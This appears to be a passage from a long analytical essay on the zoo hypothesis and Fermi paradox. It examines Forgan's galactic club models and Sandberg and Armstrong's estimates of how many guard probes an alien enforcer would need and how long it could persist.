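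One of the paper's conversions is wrong. Forgan found that H was about 2,000 for some early civilizations in the strict model, and took this to mean that each could signal to its successor for about 50 million years before the successor could receive anything. But he measured distance in kiloparsecs, and the square root of 2,000 is about 45 kiloparsecs. Light travels about 307 kiloparsecs per million years, so the advance signalling would last at most about 150,000 years. This undermines his remark that these early cultures would be well established, but it does not change which civilizations could reach their successors in time, because the conversion does not affect the sign of H.

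The equation also gives an estimate of how often the chain should break in the simpler model. Two random points in the ring are about 10 kiloparsecs apart on average, which light crosses in 33,000 years. A link breaks if the next civilization appears before the signal reaches it. With 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1,500 million years, about 6 percent of the links, or 600, should break. With 100 civilizations and the same spread, the expected number of breaks is 0.06, so about 94 percent of galaxies should have an unbroken chain.

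Forgan reported the same swings around zero for all five settings, including the one with 100 civilizations, which is hard to reconcile with his equation. In a ring 18 kiloparsecs across, H cannot fall below −324, while a gap of a million years makes it about 94,000, so the average should be far above zero. The source of the discrepancy is unclear. His main conclusion still holds for a crowded galaxy, where a chain of thousands of links is almost certain to break.

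### If the first civilization is still there

Forgan studied influence that each civilization passes on to the next, without relying on the first to keep broadcasting, so the chain survives only if every link holds. If each of 9,999 links held with a probability of 99.9 percent, the whole chain would survive only about once in 22,000 tries. Forgan acknowledged that a sufficiently long-lived civilization could influence the third, the fourth and all later ones directly, but he set this case aside. At the end of the paper he named it as the only exception to his conclusions, since such a civilization could "repair" the chain wherever it broke.

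If the first civilization or its machines persist as an enforcer, the 500th civilization doesn't need to reach the 501st in time. Both have to contend with the first, which has had longer to reach them than it had to reach the second. If the first has crossed the whole zone before the second appears, it has also done so before any later civilization appears. Whether it reaches them all in time therefore depends on the gap between the first and second civilizations.

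The gap roughly follows an exponential distribution. If its average is G and the crossing takes a time t, the chance that the second civilization appears too early is

1 − e^(−t/G)

For Hair's average gap of 246 million years, this gives a chance of about 0.03 percent at the speed of light, 0.3 percent at a tenth of that speed, 2.6 percent at a hundredth, and 23 percent at a thousandth. The table compares these results with those for the shorter average gaps that other assumptions about evolution produce.

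| Average gap between first and second | Light speed | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 million years (Hair's bell curve) | 0.03% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 23% |
| 77 million years (Brakke's 32 ordinary steps) | 0.09% | 0.8% | 8% | 57% |
| 6.7 million years (six hard steps since a galaxy-wide reset) | 1% | 9% | 62% | over 99% |
| 1 million years (one hard step) | 6% | 48% | over 99% | over 99% |

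These figures somewhat overstate the danger because they assume the second civilization always arises on the far side of the ring. The average distance is about half as great, which roughly halves the smaller percentages. Pauses along the way raise the percentages. If a civilization spreads at a hundredth of the speed of light between stops and each stop lasts a thousand years, the first row's 2.6 percent rises to about 6 percent. A civilization that relied on drifting stars would fail a little more than half the time. Any delay before the first launch also adds to the crossing time.

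Distance is therefore a minor obstacle for a persistent first civilization if the time before the next one arises is anywhere near Hair's average. If civilizations arise close together in time, distance becomes a serious obstacle and fast probes make a large difference.

Forgan thought the exception weakened the zoo hypothesis because the long-lived civilization would have to come early in the chain. But some civilization always comes first, so the doubt is whether that one lasts. If only one in 100 lasts and expands, the first to do so has an average lead of 2.5 million years over the next civilization to appear. If its probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light, there is a 93 percent chance that they will not have crossed the zone by then.

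How much this matters depends on the purpose of the influence. To shape a young culture from its beginnings, as Hair and Forgan had in mind, the older civilization must arrive before the younger one forms its own customs. An enforcer only has to arrive before the younger one launches its probes. In this example, the gap between the first two civilizations that last and expand averages about 360 million years, and an enforcer traveling at a hundredth of the speed of light has only about a 2 percent chance of arriving too late.

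### One club or many cliques

In 2016, Forgan replaced the chain with groups. The ring now ran from 6 to 10 kiloparsecs from the centre and was 2 kiloparsecs thick, with more stars toward the inside. Each civilization had a limited lifetime as well as an arrival date. Two civilizations were connected if they met the same comparison of time and distance as H and could communicate before either died out.

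The program sorts the civilizations by date and makes the earliest the leader of the first group. It then compares every later civilization with that leader and adds those that pass the test to the group. The earliest civilization left over leads a second group, and the program repeats the procedure until every civilization is in a group. Forgan calls a single group containing the whole galaxy a Galactic Club, and several groups, each with its own customs, Galactic Cliques. He ran every setting 30 times and averaged the results.

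In the first experiment, civilizations lasted about 100,000 years. When their arrival times had a spread of 100 million years, nearly every civilization was in its own group until there were more than 300. When the spread was 1 million years and there were more than 1,000 civilizations, the number of groups fell to about three.

He then fixed the number of civilizations at 500 and varied their lifetimes. A single club formed only when the average lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years, and it formed more easily when the civilizations arose close together. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) gets a similar figure from the typical distance between civilizations. If the galaxy has only two, they must last about 200,000 years to discover each other.

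Forgan concluded that a galactic club requires long-lived civilizations that arrive at nearly the same time, whereas in Hair's view widely spaced arrivals help the first civilization. Forgan also claimed that even a single ancient, long-lived civilization would fail to unite the galaxy, because cliques could still form far away from it.

His own equation does not support the stronger claim. The greatest distance in his ring is about 20 kiloparsecs, so the first civilization's signals could already have reached any civilization that arises more than about 65,000 years after it. With 500 civilizations and a spread of 100 million years, the second arises about 30 million years after the first on average, and the chance that it arises within 65,000 years is about 0.2 percent. In the other 99.8 percent of galaxies, a first civilization that was still broadcasting would have every other civilization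 in its group. Even with a spread of only 1 million years, this would happen in at least 80 percent of galaxies.

The galaxy splits into separate groups because its civilizations are short-lived. A leader that lasts 100,000 years has usually been dead for almost 30 million years when the second civilization arises. For all 500 to join its group, it would have to last until the final one appeared, about 600 million years later. Forgan tried to represent an ancient civilization by combining a short average lifetime with a wide variation, but that gives long lives to civilizations at random, so the first one may still die young. Whether an enforcer could keep working for hundreds of millions of years is a serious question, but the answer depends on its durability and hardly at all on the size of the galaxy.

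The count of three groups is also hard to reproduce from the paper's rules. A thousand civilizations with a spread of 1 million years arise over about 6.5 million years. A leader that lives for 100,000 years can reach newcomers for at most 165,000 years after it arises, even if its last signal crosses the whole ring. Covering the whole period would therefore take at least 39 leaders. The program may have applied the lifetimes differently than described, so its exact counts and the 250,000-year threshold deserve little weight.

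Forgan acknowledged that cliques might later meet and negotiate, or that a dominant one might impose its rules on the rest by political or military means. He thought a galaxy-wide ban on contact, if there is one, most likely came about this way. An enforcer could therefore start as one of these cliques, although it would have to overcome established rivals.

### A signal is not control

Forgan's tests use the speed of light because nothing can travel faster. If light cannot arrive in time, neither can a spacecraft. Light arriving in time shows only that influence was possible.

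An early civilization would not know which planets will produce others, so it would have to transmit its message to all the promising ones for as long as newcomers might appear. The newcomers would have to listen in the right way, understand the message and agree to follow it. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024) models a galactic club of this kind, in which the first society contacts later ones by radio or with probes that do not copy themselves, and establishes norms. The model assumes that the club lasts longer than the present age of the galaxy. Its members could still ignore the norms and launch probes.

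A distant enforcer would learn of a probe launch too late to stop it. If the launch took place on the other side of the zone, the news would take 65,000 years to arrive, and a response at the speed of light would take another 65,000. By then, probes flying at a tenth of the speed of light would be 13,000 light-years from home and could have copied themselves many times. To stop a launch, the enforcer would need machines in or near the system where it happens.

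In his 2011 paper, Forgan also gave a version of H for physical presence, which replaces the speed of light with the speed of a spacecraft. As a lower limit, he used the speed of the fastest human craft, about one hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, and noted that physical presence would then be essentially impossible. At that speed, a ship would need 6.5 billion years to cross the zone. Probes a thousand times faster would take 6.5 million years and would usually arrive in time, so the result depends on the speed chosen. Hanson and colleagues use the same kind of test in their model of visible expansion, where one civilization precludes another if its frontier arrives before the other appears.

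Hair considered physical arrival as well as influence. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he observed that the first civilization, even traveling at a modest fraction of the speed of light, could reach the second one's planetary system long before the second evolved. He then asked whether the second would be allowed to evolve at all.

A civilization may also spread through a region without being able to control it. Sandberg and colleagues separately assume that a civilization can expand over a large volume and that it can keep control of that volume against others. They consider the first assumption well supported by the work on intergalactic probes. For the second to hold, the civilization must maintain control against both newcomers that arise inside the volume and equally advanced rivals at its edge. They leave open whether it could defend its territory against such rivals, and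 accept that their explanation of the silence fails if it could not.

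## What it takes to stop a young civilization from spreading

Even after its machines have reached every star, an enforcer still has to deal with each new civilization that arises. It must notice the newcomer, judge how close it is to launching self-replicating probes, act before the launch, and catch any probes that leave anyway. It must make almost no mistakes, because one successful probe is enough for the newcomer to spread. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes Tipler stressing this point.

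*Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster by Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), estimates what it takes to stop a young civilization from spreading. The poster is about deadly probes, but most of its reasoning applies to any enforcer. It models how quickly guards must respond to a new civilization and how many guards are needed to catch the probes that civilization launches.

### How fast the response must be

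In the poster's containment model, the time from when a civilization becomes detectable to when it launches its probes follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 200 years and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 0.25, so about two-thirds of civilizations launch between 156 and 257 years after they become detectable. The enforcer needs a fixed time to respond, and any civilization that launches sooner escapes.

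If the response takes 100 years, a single civilization has a 0.28 percent chance of escaping, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 civilizations escapes is 1 − 0.9972^1000, or about 94 percent. If the response takes 50 years, the chance for a single civilization falls to about 1.5 in 100 million, and the chance that any of the 1,000 escapes is about 1 in 68,000.

Both the median and the spread are guesses. Allen Tough, who argued for searching the solar system for small alien probes, thought humans could build intelligent machines to explore the galaxy within 200 years, and perhaps within 40. He wrote this about a century after the first radio transmitters, so his range is roughly 140 to 300 years after humans became detectable by radio. This fits the poster's median, but it is only one person's guess, and it covers only humans.

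The spread matters more because the enforcer's success depends on the fastest civilization, not the typical one. With σ at 0.25, only one civilization in 360 launches within a century. That spread seems narrow for species that share no biology or history. The next table gives the longest response time, in years, that keeps the total chance of any escape at 1 percent, with the median still at 200 years.

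| σ | Two-thirds of launches fall between | 1,000 civilizations | 10,000 civilizations | 1 million civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 156 and 257 years | 69 | 61 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 121 and 330 years | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| 1 | 74 and 544 years | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

A thousand times as many civilizations would shorten the allowed response time only from 69 years to 49, but a wider spread could shorten it to months. Every entry scales with the median, so a median of 1,000 years would make them all five times longer. The poster's 50 years is therefore not a reliable safety limit, but under any of these assumptions the response has to be several times faster than the typical civilization.

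### How close the guards must be

News of a civilization travels at the speed of light, so it takes d years to reach a guard d light-years away. If the guard sends craft at a fraction v of the speed of light, they take another d/v years to arrive. The response therefore takes at least d + d/v years, plus any time the guard spends deciding.

The table shows how far away a guard post could be and still respond within 50 years, if the decision takes no time. The last column assumes that the posts form an efficient grid and that there is one star for every 7 to 10 cubic parsecs, as there is near the Sun. A parsec is about 3.26 light-years.

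| Speed of the response (fraction of light speed) | Farthest post, in light-years | Stars per post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a beam weapon or a message) | 25 | 130 to 180 |
| 0.5 | 17 | about 40 to 50 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | about 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | at least one post at every star |

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. An enforcer whose craft travel at a tenth of the speed of light therefore needs a post at nearly every star, or in every system if it must respond in less than 50 years. One post could cover many stars only if it had beam weapons or craft that fly at a large fraction of the speed of light.

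A guard in the same system can also detect a young civilization earlier. A post 25 light-years away may have to wait for radio signals, but a local guard could see fields and towns, and humans farmed for about 10,000 years before they had radio. With that much warning, it hardly matters whether the guard takes 50 years or 500 to respond.

The early civilization also has to judge what it sees. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme for taking Mercury apart, the builders begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. Each batch of new collectors takes five years to process and put into orbit, and supplies the power to mine more of the planet. The builders remove most of Mercury's mass in the last four of the 31 years, so for the first 27 the project might look like an ambitious mining operation.

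A guard 25 light-years away would see the first panels six years before the project was finished. Even if it fired a beam weapon at once, the beam would arrive 19 years too late. If only the last four years of work look alarming, a guard with a beam weapon must be within 2 light-years to stop the project in time. A guard whose craft fly at a tenth of the speed of light must be within about 0.4 light-years, far closer than the nearest star.

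A civilization that followed Tipler's plan would give even less warning. It might launch a single probe, which could look like any other scientific mission until it began to copy itself. To tell the difference, the guard would have to inspect individual spacecraft or read their builders' plans. A cautious guard could stop every craft leaving the system, but that would mean stopping harmless ones too.

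### Catching probes that have already left

The poster's second model concerns probes that get away. If the enforcer scatters its guards at random, with an average density of ρ per unit volume, a sphere of radius r contains (4π/3)ρr³ guards on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−(4π/3)ρr³).

The model gives a rival probe three occasions on which a guard might catch it, at distances of up to r1, r2 and r3. Natural candidates for the three are the launch, the braking at the destination and the start of copying there. The probe escapes only if no guard is near enough on any of them, which has the probability

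e^(−(4π/3)ρ(r1³ + r2³ + r3³))

If the civilization launches N probes, the expected number of escapes is N times this probability. Requiring that number to be below one, and solving for ρ, gives the poster's condition:

ρ > (3/4π) ln N / (r1³ + r2³ + r3³)

Sandberg and Armstrong set N at 4 billion, about the number of galaxies a civilization could reach at 99 percent of the speed of light. The natural logarithm of 4 billion is 22.1. If the three distances are equal, a sphere of that radius must contain a third of 22.1, or about 7.4 guards, however large the sphere is.

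The enforcer needs 7.4 guards in each sphere whose radius is the distance at which a guard can detect a probe. If that distance is 50 astronomical units, or 50 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the sphere is about the size of a solar system. If it is one parsec, the sphere has a volume of 4.2 cubic parsecs, so the enforcer needs 1.8 guards per cubic parsec. At the star density near the Sun, that is between 13 and 18 guards per star.

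Although they see 4,000 times farther, the longer-range guards are more numerous because they also cover the space between the stars. The shorter-range guards stay inside planetary systems and watch only those.

Neither number is hard for self-replicating machines to reach. At 1.8 per cubic parsec, the ring that Forgan used in 2016 would hold about 700 billion guards. After 40 doublings, one machine would become about 1.1 trillion, which is more than enough. Fewer guards would be needed if they were placed in a regular grid, where about 0.35 per cubic parsec would put every point within a parsec of a guard.

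### Which numbers the result depends on

The number of probes hardly matters, because only its logarithm enters the condition. Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance of 40 probes per galaxy raises N to 165 billion, but the requirement rises only from 7.4 to 8.6 guards per solar system. Beren (2026), in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, estimates that sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take between a billion and a trillion of them, which corresponds to 6.9 to 9.2 guards.

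The condition is also lenient. If an average of one probe escapes, the chance that at least one gets away is about 63 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes 8.9 guards per solar system, and reducing it to one in a million takes 12.

The detection distance matters far more, because the number of guards needed is inversely proportional to its cube. If guards can detect a probe only within 5 astronomical units instead of 50, the enforcer needs a thousand times as many guards, or about 7,400 per solar system. So a young civilization could gain much more by making its probes hard to see than by launching more of them.

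Guards are unlikely to be able to see a probe's launch, its arrival and its activity after landing from equal distances. Accelerating one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-ton fusion probes to 80 percent of the speed of light takes about as much energy as humanity uses in a year and a half. When it arrives, the probe burns nearly all of its mass to bring 30 grams to rest, releasing the energy of roughly a thousand megatons of TNT. After that, the guards have to find a 30-gram machine on an asteroid. The largest of the three distances will dominate the sum of their cubes. If only the launch is visible from a parsec away, the enforcer needs about 5.3 guards per cubic parsec instead of 1.8.

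The formula also treats the probes as independent, although probes from one civilization usually share a launch site. A guard close enough to see one launch will probably see them all. With 7.4 guards per detection volume, the chance that no guard is near the site is about 1 in 1,600. If none is, the probes have only two later chances of detection to survive, and about 1,600 of the 4 billion would do so. The expected number of escapes is still one, but it comes from rare failures in which many probes escape together.

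Detection may not be enough, either. Sandberg and Armstrong give a much higher figure, about 63,000 guards per solar system, if each probe needs its own interceptor. This is the square root of the number of probes, 4 billion, so it depends strongly on the size of the launch. A trillion probes would require a million guards per system.

The number of interceptors needed also depends on where they stop the probes. Stopping all 4 billion probes in the system they leave from would take 4 billion interceptors there, but if the probes fly to separate destinations and guards wait at each, one interceptor per destination might be enough. Guards that can copy themselves don't need to keep 4 billion ready. Starting with seven or eight, they could build that many in 29 doublings, which would fit into the 31 years of work on Mercury if each doubling took about a year.

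Guards would have to act before the launch began. Light takes almost seven hours to travel 50 astronomical units. If the launchers used the Sun's full output and finished within the six hours Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, a guard at that distance would not see the first probe leave until after the last one had gone.

A laser fired at that moment from near the launch site would take about a month to catch a probe flying at 99 percent of the speed of light. By then, the probe would be some 5,000 astronomical units away and, folded for the flight, would present a target of one square centimetre. Guards at the destination would have an easier task, but most of the 4 billion target galaxies would lie outside the enforcer's domain and have no guards. An enforcer that controls only the Milky Way, or a few hundred galaxies, would therefore have to stop an intergalactic launch before it happened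 or very soon afterwards.

### Whether the guards would win

Detecting a newcomer is of little use if the newcomer can defeat the guards. Sandberg and colleagues consider this problem because their own explanation of the silence depends on whether the guards can win. They propose that old civilizations are lying dormant until the universe is colder, when the same amount of energy will allow far more computation. Autonomous machines would protect their domains in the meantime, and might enforce rules such as a ban on launching self-replicating probes for large-scale settlement.

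The argument for the defenders' advantage is that they can stockpile as much equipment at home as local material allows, while an attacker has to carry everything across interstellar space. A 30-gram probe arriving in a guarded system may face machines that have had millions of years to prepare and a whole planetary system to build from. It would be at its weakest just after landing. A more conservative design, Robert Freitas's 500-ton probe of 1980, needs 500 years to copy itself, which would give the guards centuries to find it.

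Guards might also scatter dust in the path of fast probes, which are fragile. To stop nearly all of 4 billion probes flying at 99 percent of the speed of light, a dust cloud would need about 22 dangerous grains for every square centimetre of its surface. A shell of such dust around the Sun, as large as the Earth's orbit, would take as much material as an asteroid 40 kilometres wide. Shielding could protect the probes, and slower probes can survive larger grains. Still, the estimate suggests that an interceptor can take very few resources if the guards are already in place.

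At the newcomer's home, however, the newcomer may have the advantage of local resources. If the enforcer has to send a force from another star, it must use resources to transport it. Sandberg and colleagues note that the enforcer can compensate by calling for help. The call spreads outward at the speed of light, and the resources that can join the attack grow with the square of the time since it was sent.

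After 50 years, the call for reinforcements would have reached between 1,500 and 2,100 stars, if stars are as closely spaced there as they are near the Sun. Craft travelling from the farthest of these at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 500 years to arrive. They could win a long siege, but they would come too late to prevent a launch.

Which effect dominates depends on how strong the defence is and how efficiently the attacker can move its equipment. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with Lanchester's square law, a model of warfare in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. In their version, a defended region of radius r can hold out for a time proportional to r^(2/3), and the resources the attacker needs grow as r². The region's value grows as r³, so small regions offer the attacker the least value for the resources used.

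A large civilization might rationally overlook small new ones or prevent them from appearing. But a civilization trying to stop others from spreading cannot overlook them, because a single breakout can eventually fill the galaxy. It has to keep enough force in each system to defeat a newcomer before the newcomer builds up its own. A guard that arrived millions of years earlier could build that force from the outer planets and asteroids, if it started soon enough.

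An equally advanced rival from outside the domain is a different problem. Sandberg and colleagues expect two large civilizations whose borders meet to have nearly equal resources, since each can draw on whatever its signals have had time to reach. They could fight, settle on a boundary or merge. The defender might also threaten to destroy everything an invader hopes to gain. This would deter a rival that only wants resources, but not one that objects to how the defender is using them.

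### Telling newcomers about the rule

The enforcer would have less fighting to do if newcomers knew the rule and obeyed it. In a post described in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024), the science fiction writer James Cambias argues that a forbidden zone has to be announced. Firing without warning on approaching ships is a clumsy way to tell them to keep out, and their owners may fire back. If the owners already hold many star systems, the result is a large war.

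In *The Zoo Hypothesis: Objections* (2024), Cambias describes protectors who surround a region tens of light-years in radius with guard posts, because posts around a single planetary system would be in plain view of its inhabitants. Beacons on the boundary warn visitors that the region is off limits. The beacons need a range about as large as the region's radius, so that ships learn of the ban well before they arrive. The inhabitants might not be able to see the beacons around their own region, but they should see those around other protected regions. In a comment on the Centauri Dreams article, Cambias added that the sky should be full of such beacons.

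His argument applies best to a galaxy where some civilizations are already expanding and somebody wants to keep them away from young worlds. An enforcer that has stopped every breakout has no expanding civilizations inside its domain. It needs public beacons only along the outer edge, if anywhere, because it may meet strangers there. Inside the domain, only the young civilizations need to know the rule, and a guard in the same system could tell each of them privately.

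One reader of Centauri Dreams suggested that if the first civilization quarantined every later one and explained the policy when it released them, the policy could continue after the first civilization was gone. Another reader doubted that civilizations with different biology and culture would accept a rule inherited from strangers. A guard that could enforce the rule would not need their agreement.

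Staying silent also has a drawback for the enforcer. A civilization that doesn't know about the enforcer can't be deterred, so it may innocently prepare a launch that the enforcer then has to stop by force. But a civilization that has been warned knows it has an opponent, which gives it a reason to build hidden launchers or smaller probes. The best time to announce the rule is therefore probably when the civilization is close to being able to launch but can't yet resist. If the enforcer waited until then, younger civilizations would not know that any rule existed.

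### How much work each policy requires

An enforcer has the most time to act if it prevents intelligent life from arising. On Earth, more than 3 million years passed between the first stone tools and the first spacecraft. A machine that visited once every 100,000 years would have had about 30 chances to intervene, against animals that could not fight back. It would not have needed beam weapons, nearby reinforcements or interceptors. Sandberg and colleagues call prevention the most trivial way to keep young civilizations from misbehaving, though they note that it conflicts with the fact that humans exist.

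If the enforcer waits for civilizations to appear and then destroys them, the containment model applies directly. To keep the total chance of a breakout at 1 percent over 1,000 civilizations, it can have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing with each one. A guard in every system makes such a low failure rate much more plausible, because it can act on early signs such as farming. After destroying a civilization, the guard has no more work to do in that system until another intelligent species evolves.

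Letting civilizations live makes the task much longer. Suppose 1,000 civilizations each survive for a million years under a ban on expansion. The guards have to succeed through a combined 10 million centuries of civilized life. To keep the total chance of a breakout to 1 percent, their failure rate can be only one in a billion per civilization per century. They could fail by misreading a launch, missing a probe too small to see or facing a weapon they did not expect. This policy also lets the inhabitants study the guards and try again, whereas the poster's model gives each civilization only one chance to spread before time runs out.

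Sandberg and colleagues see two ways to keep a young civilization from becoming harder to contain as it learns. The older civilization can limit the younger one's technology, or it can eventually bring the younger one into its own system. A limit would have to cover research as well as construction, since a civilization that understood how to build self-replicating probes could prepare one in secret. Admission would shorten the time each civilization had to be watched. If it came after 1,000 years, the permitted failure rate would rise to one in a million per century, but the older civilization would then have to trust the new members or keep watching them along with its own machines.

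## Whether the enforcer could hold together for millions of years

If a guard on one side of the galactic habitable zone asked the other side for instructions, the answer would arrive 130,000 years later. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so it has existed long enough for little more than two such exchanges.

The enforcer must also last much longer than its head start, because the silence has to continue until today. In Hair's model with 10,000 civilizations and a spread of 1 billion years, the first civilization arises about 3.9 billion years before the average date. If humans arrived at about the average date, an enforcer that took control early would have had to last almost 4 billion years.

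Over millions of years, small risks add up. With a constant 1 percent chance of collapse per million years, an enforcer would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 million years and practically no chance of lasting 3.9 billion. To have even odds of lasting 3.9 billion years, its risk of collapse would have to be about 1 in 5,600 per million years.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask how long institutions could remain stable with the help of artificial general intelligence. They list past causes of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Machines could avoid ageing, but an enforcer would still face the other dangers, along with copying errors and rebellious colonies.

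### Decisions made before launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. An enforcer that lasts is a singleton by definition, but the definition doesn't show that such an enforcer is possible.

Sandberg and colleagues give a reason to expect singletons among old civilizations. Powerful technology may let a small group destroy everyone else, by accident or on purpose, so the civilizations that survive it would mostly be ones that learned to control their own members. They think very good coordination would be enough, even if imperfect.

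They argue that, despite the distance, decisions made before launch could remain in force after the colonies lose contact, especially if those decisions are self-enforcing. Every guard could carry the same rule against unauthorized expansion and apply it to other guards as well as to newcomers. A guard that broke the rule would then have to defeat its neighbours, which could act without waiting 130,000 years for orders.

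This would also let the enforcer outlive its makers. But if the makers survive, they may change their minds, like Hart's Vegans. If the machines obey new orders, one generation that loses interest in the policy can end it. If they don't, the makers' descendants are policed like everyone else. Sandberg and colleagues accept the second arrangement in their scenario, where the machines also stop parts of the founding civilization from using its stored resources too early.

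A fixed policy is difficult to correct. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization unsure of its values might leave room for other values in its plan, because it may not be able to renegotiate once the probes have left. But a policy that allows revision can also drift. Even under a fixed rule, guards have to decide what counts as a civilization or a self-replicating probe. Guards on opposite sides of the galaxy could come to different conclusions and not find out for 65,000 years.

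Natural selection could make the drift worse. Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the cosmic commons* that selection may eventually determine how colonists at a frontier behave, including how long they stay at each stop and how many seeds they launch. Suppose one machine in a trillion has a fault that makes it leave 1 percent more copies per generation than the others. After about 2,800 generations, its descendants would make up half the population. An enforcer could remove most of this advantage by letting guards build copies only to replace lost ones, but it would have to enforce that limit too.

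Guards would also be surrounded by unused resources. In a 2015 post collected in *Our Future*, Hanson thinks that a galaxy policed by deadly probes is unstable, because some of the probes would occasionally try to grow rapidly inside a region they seemed to control. Once one attempt succeeded on a large enough scale, the other probes would have little chance of stopping it. He concedes that the makers might not have programmed their probes to try this, but thinks that unlikely. His argument is strongest for probes whose goal is to gain resources for themselves. A guard whose only goal is to prevent expansion would have no reason to start growing unless its goal had already changed.

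### Backup copies

Micrometeorites, cosmic rays or other accidents would eventually destroy any single machine. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) calculated how many copies something needs for a chance of surviving forever.

Let μ be the probability that an accident destroys a given copy within a fixed period, such as a century. If there are N copies and their fates are independent, the probability of losing all of them in the same period is μ^N. As long as one copy survives, it can replace the others before the next period. If N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the chance of surviving forever is

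P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

If the number of copies never changes, every factor is the same number below 1, and the product shrinks to zero. For P to stay above zero, the risks μ^N(t) must have a finite sum, so the number of copies has to grow. Sandberg and Armstrong proved that logarithmic growth is enough. If N(t) is the logarithm of t to the base a, then

μ^N(t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/μ) / ln a

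The sum of t^(−b) over all periods is finite if b is greater than 1, which requires a to be less than 1/μ. There must also be at least one copy at the start.

For example, suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of destruction per century. An archive starts with two copies and adds another each time its age grows tenfold, so it has three after 1,000 years, four after 10,000 and eight after 100 million. Each stage lasts ten times as long as the last, but the extra copy makes each century 100 times safer, so the risk per stage falls tenfold. The chance of ever losing all the copies is about 0.1 percent. If the archive instead added a copy each time its age grew a thousandfold, each stage would be ten times riskier than the last, and the archive would eventually disappear.

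An enforcer only has to last until now, so it may not need to add copies. Five copies with the same risk would have a 99.99 percent chance of lasting 100 million years.

One surviving archive can't police a galaxy, but guarding every system doesn't take many more copies per system. If each of 100 billion systems had ten guards, the chance that any system would lose all ten in the same century, at any time in 100 million years, would be about 0.1 percent. The poster *Hunters in the dark* requires close to ten guards per system for catching probes. Neighbouring systems could also send new guards to an empty one.

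These estimates assume that accidents strike each copy independently. Sandberg and Armstrong also consider a case in which some copies always survive or fail together. If 90 percent of them do, 70 copies are as safe as eight independent ones. The required number still grows only logarithmically with time.

They expect the main danger to come from risks that affect all the copies in the same way, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. Several independent systems could do this job and repair one another, but this redundancy does not help against an outside event that destroys everything at once. If the risk of such an event never declines toward zero, the enforcer cannot survive indefinitely.

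A design flaw shared by all of an enforcer's guards is probably a greater danger to it than any natural disaster, because a newcomer that learned to fool one guard could fool them all. The makers could use several designs, but they would then have to get each one right, and the guards might disagree about when to act.

### Copying errors and predatory probes

Random errors in the guards' programs are easier to control. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping per century, and every machine keeps eleven copies of its program. Once a century, the machine compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. A bit changes permanently only if at least six of its eleven copies flip in the same century. With a trillion machines and a billion bits in each program, the chance that even one program changes in 100 million years is about 1 in 2 million.

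This calculation assumes that the bits flip independently and that the comparison works, and it doesn't account for mistakes in the original program. So probes might still mutate, and some might become predators that take other probes apart for materials. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators could explain why we see no probes. The predators could also destroy an enforcer's guards.

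Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated this on a network of 500 stars between 7 and 10 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists apply to animals such as foxes and rabbits. With R thousand prey and P thousand predators at a star, the equations are

change in R = bR(1 − R/K) − dRP − departures + arrivals

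change in P = b′RP − d′P − departures + arrivals

Here b is the rate at which prey copy themselves, K is the number of prey the star's resources can support, and d measures how quickly predators destroy prey. Predators multiply at a rate that depends on b′ and the number of prey, and die off at rate d′. Both kinds of probe also travel to neighbouring stars.

Forgan set K, the number of prey that could be supported, to 20,000 and started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star. The populations rose and fell about every 9 million years, and the swings gradually died out. When very few probes travelled between stars, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle. When he varied the prey's copying rate, K or the rate of travel between stars, the total populations often kept fluctuating. But prey survived throughout the galaxy in every case, and he concluded that predators do not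 explain the absence of probes.

In Forgan's equations, if there is no travel, the two populations balance when the prey population, R, equals d′/b′. He set both rates to 1, which gives 1,000 prey and about 430 predators per star. The predators therefore keep the prey 95 percent below the number the star could support, without eliminating them.

In Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other*, Forgan said that the total number of probes stayed high however hungry he made the predators. The runs in his paper don't test this, because they keep b′ and d′, the rates that determine the balance, fixed. If predators multiplied a thousand times as readily, the balance would be one prey probe per star, and chance could easily eliminate it. The equations can't show such an extinction, because they let populations shrink to tiny fractions of a probe but never to zero.

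*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) adds that fluctuating populations make Forgan's result harder to interpret, since we might be living at a time when predator and prey probes are both scarce. It also suggests designing probes to recognize mutated probes as their own kind, so that they do not eat one another. An enforcer could not safely do this, because its guards would ignore the mutants they most need to stop.

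A balance between predators and prey would not be enough for an enforcer either, since the surviving prey could start a new expansion. Forgan's predators die off when prey become scarce, but guards can build replacements from asteroids, so their numbers need not fall. If the enforcer keeps the number of guards at each star above b/d, the prey decline toward zero. With Forgan's values, that takes 450 guards per star. His values are only illustrative, but a permanent garrison could eliminate mutants in conditions where predators would not.

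### Rival fleets and borders

The guards might also split into two factions of similar strength. *Hunters in the dark* includes a model of two rival probe populations, in which both sides keep building probes until the resources run out.

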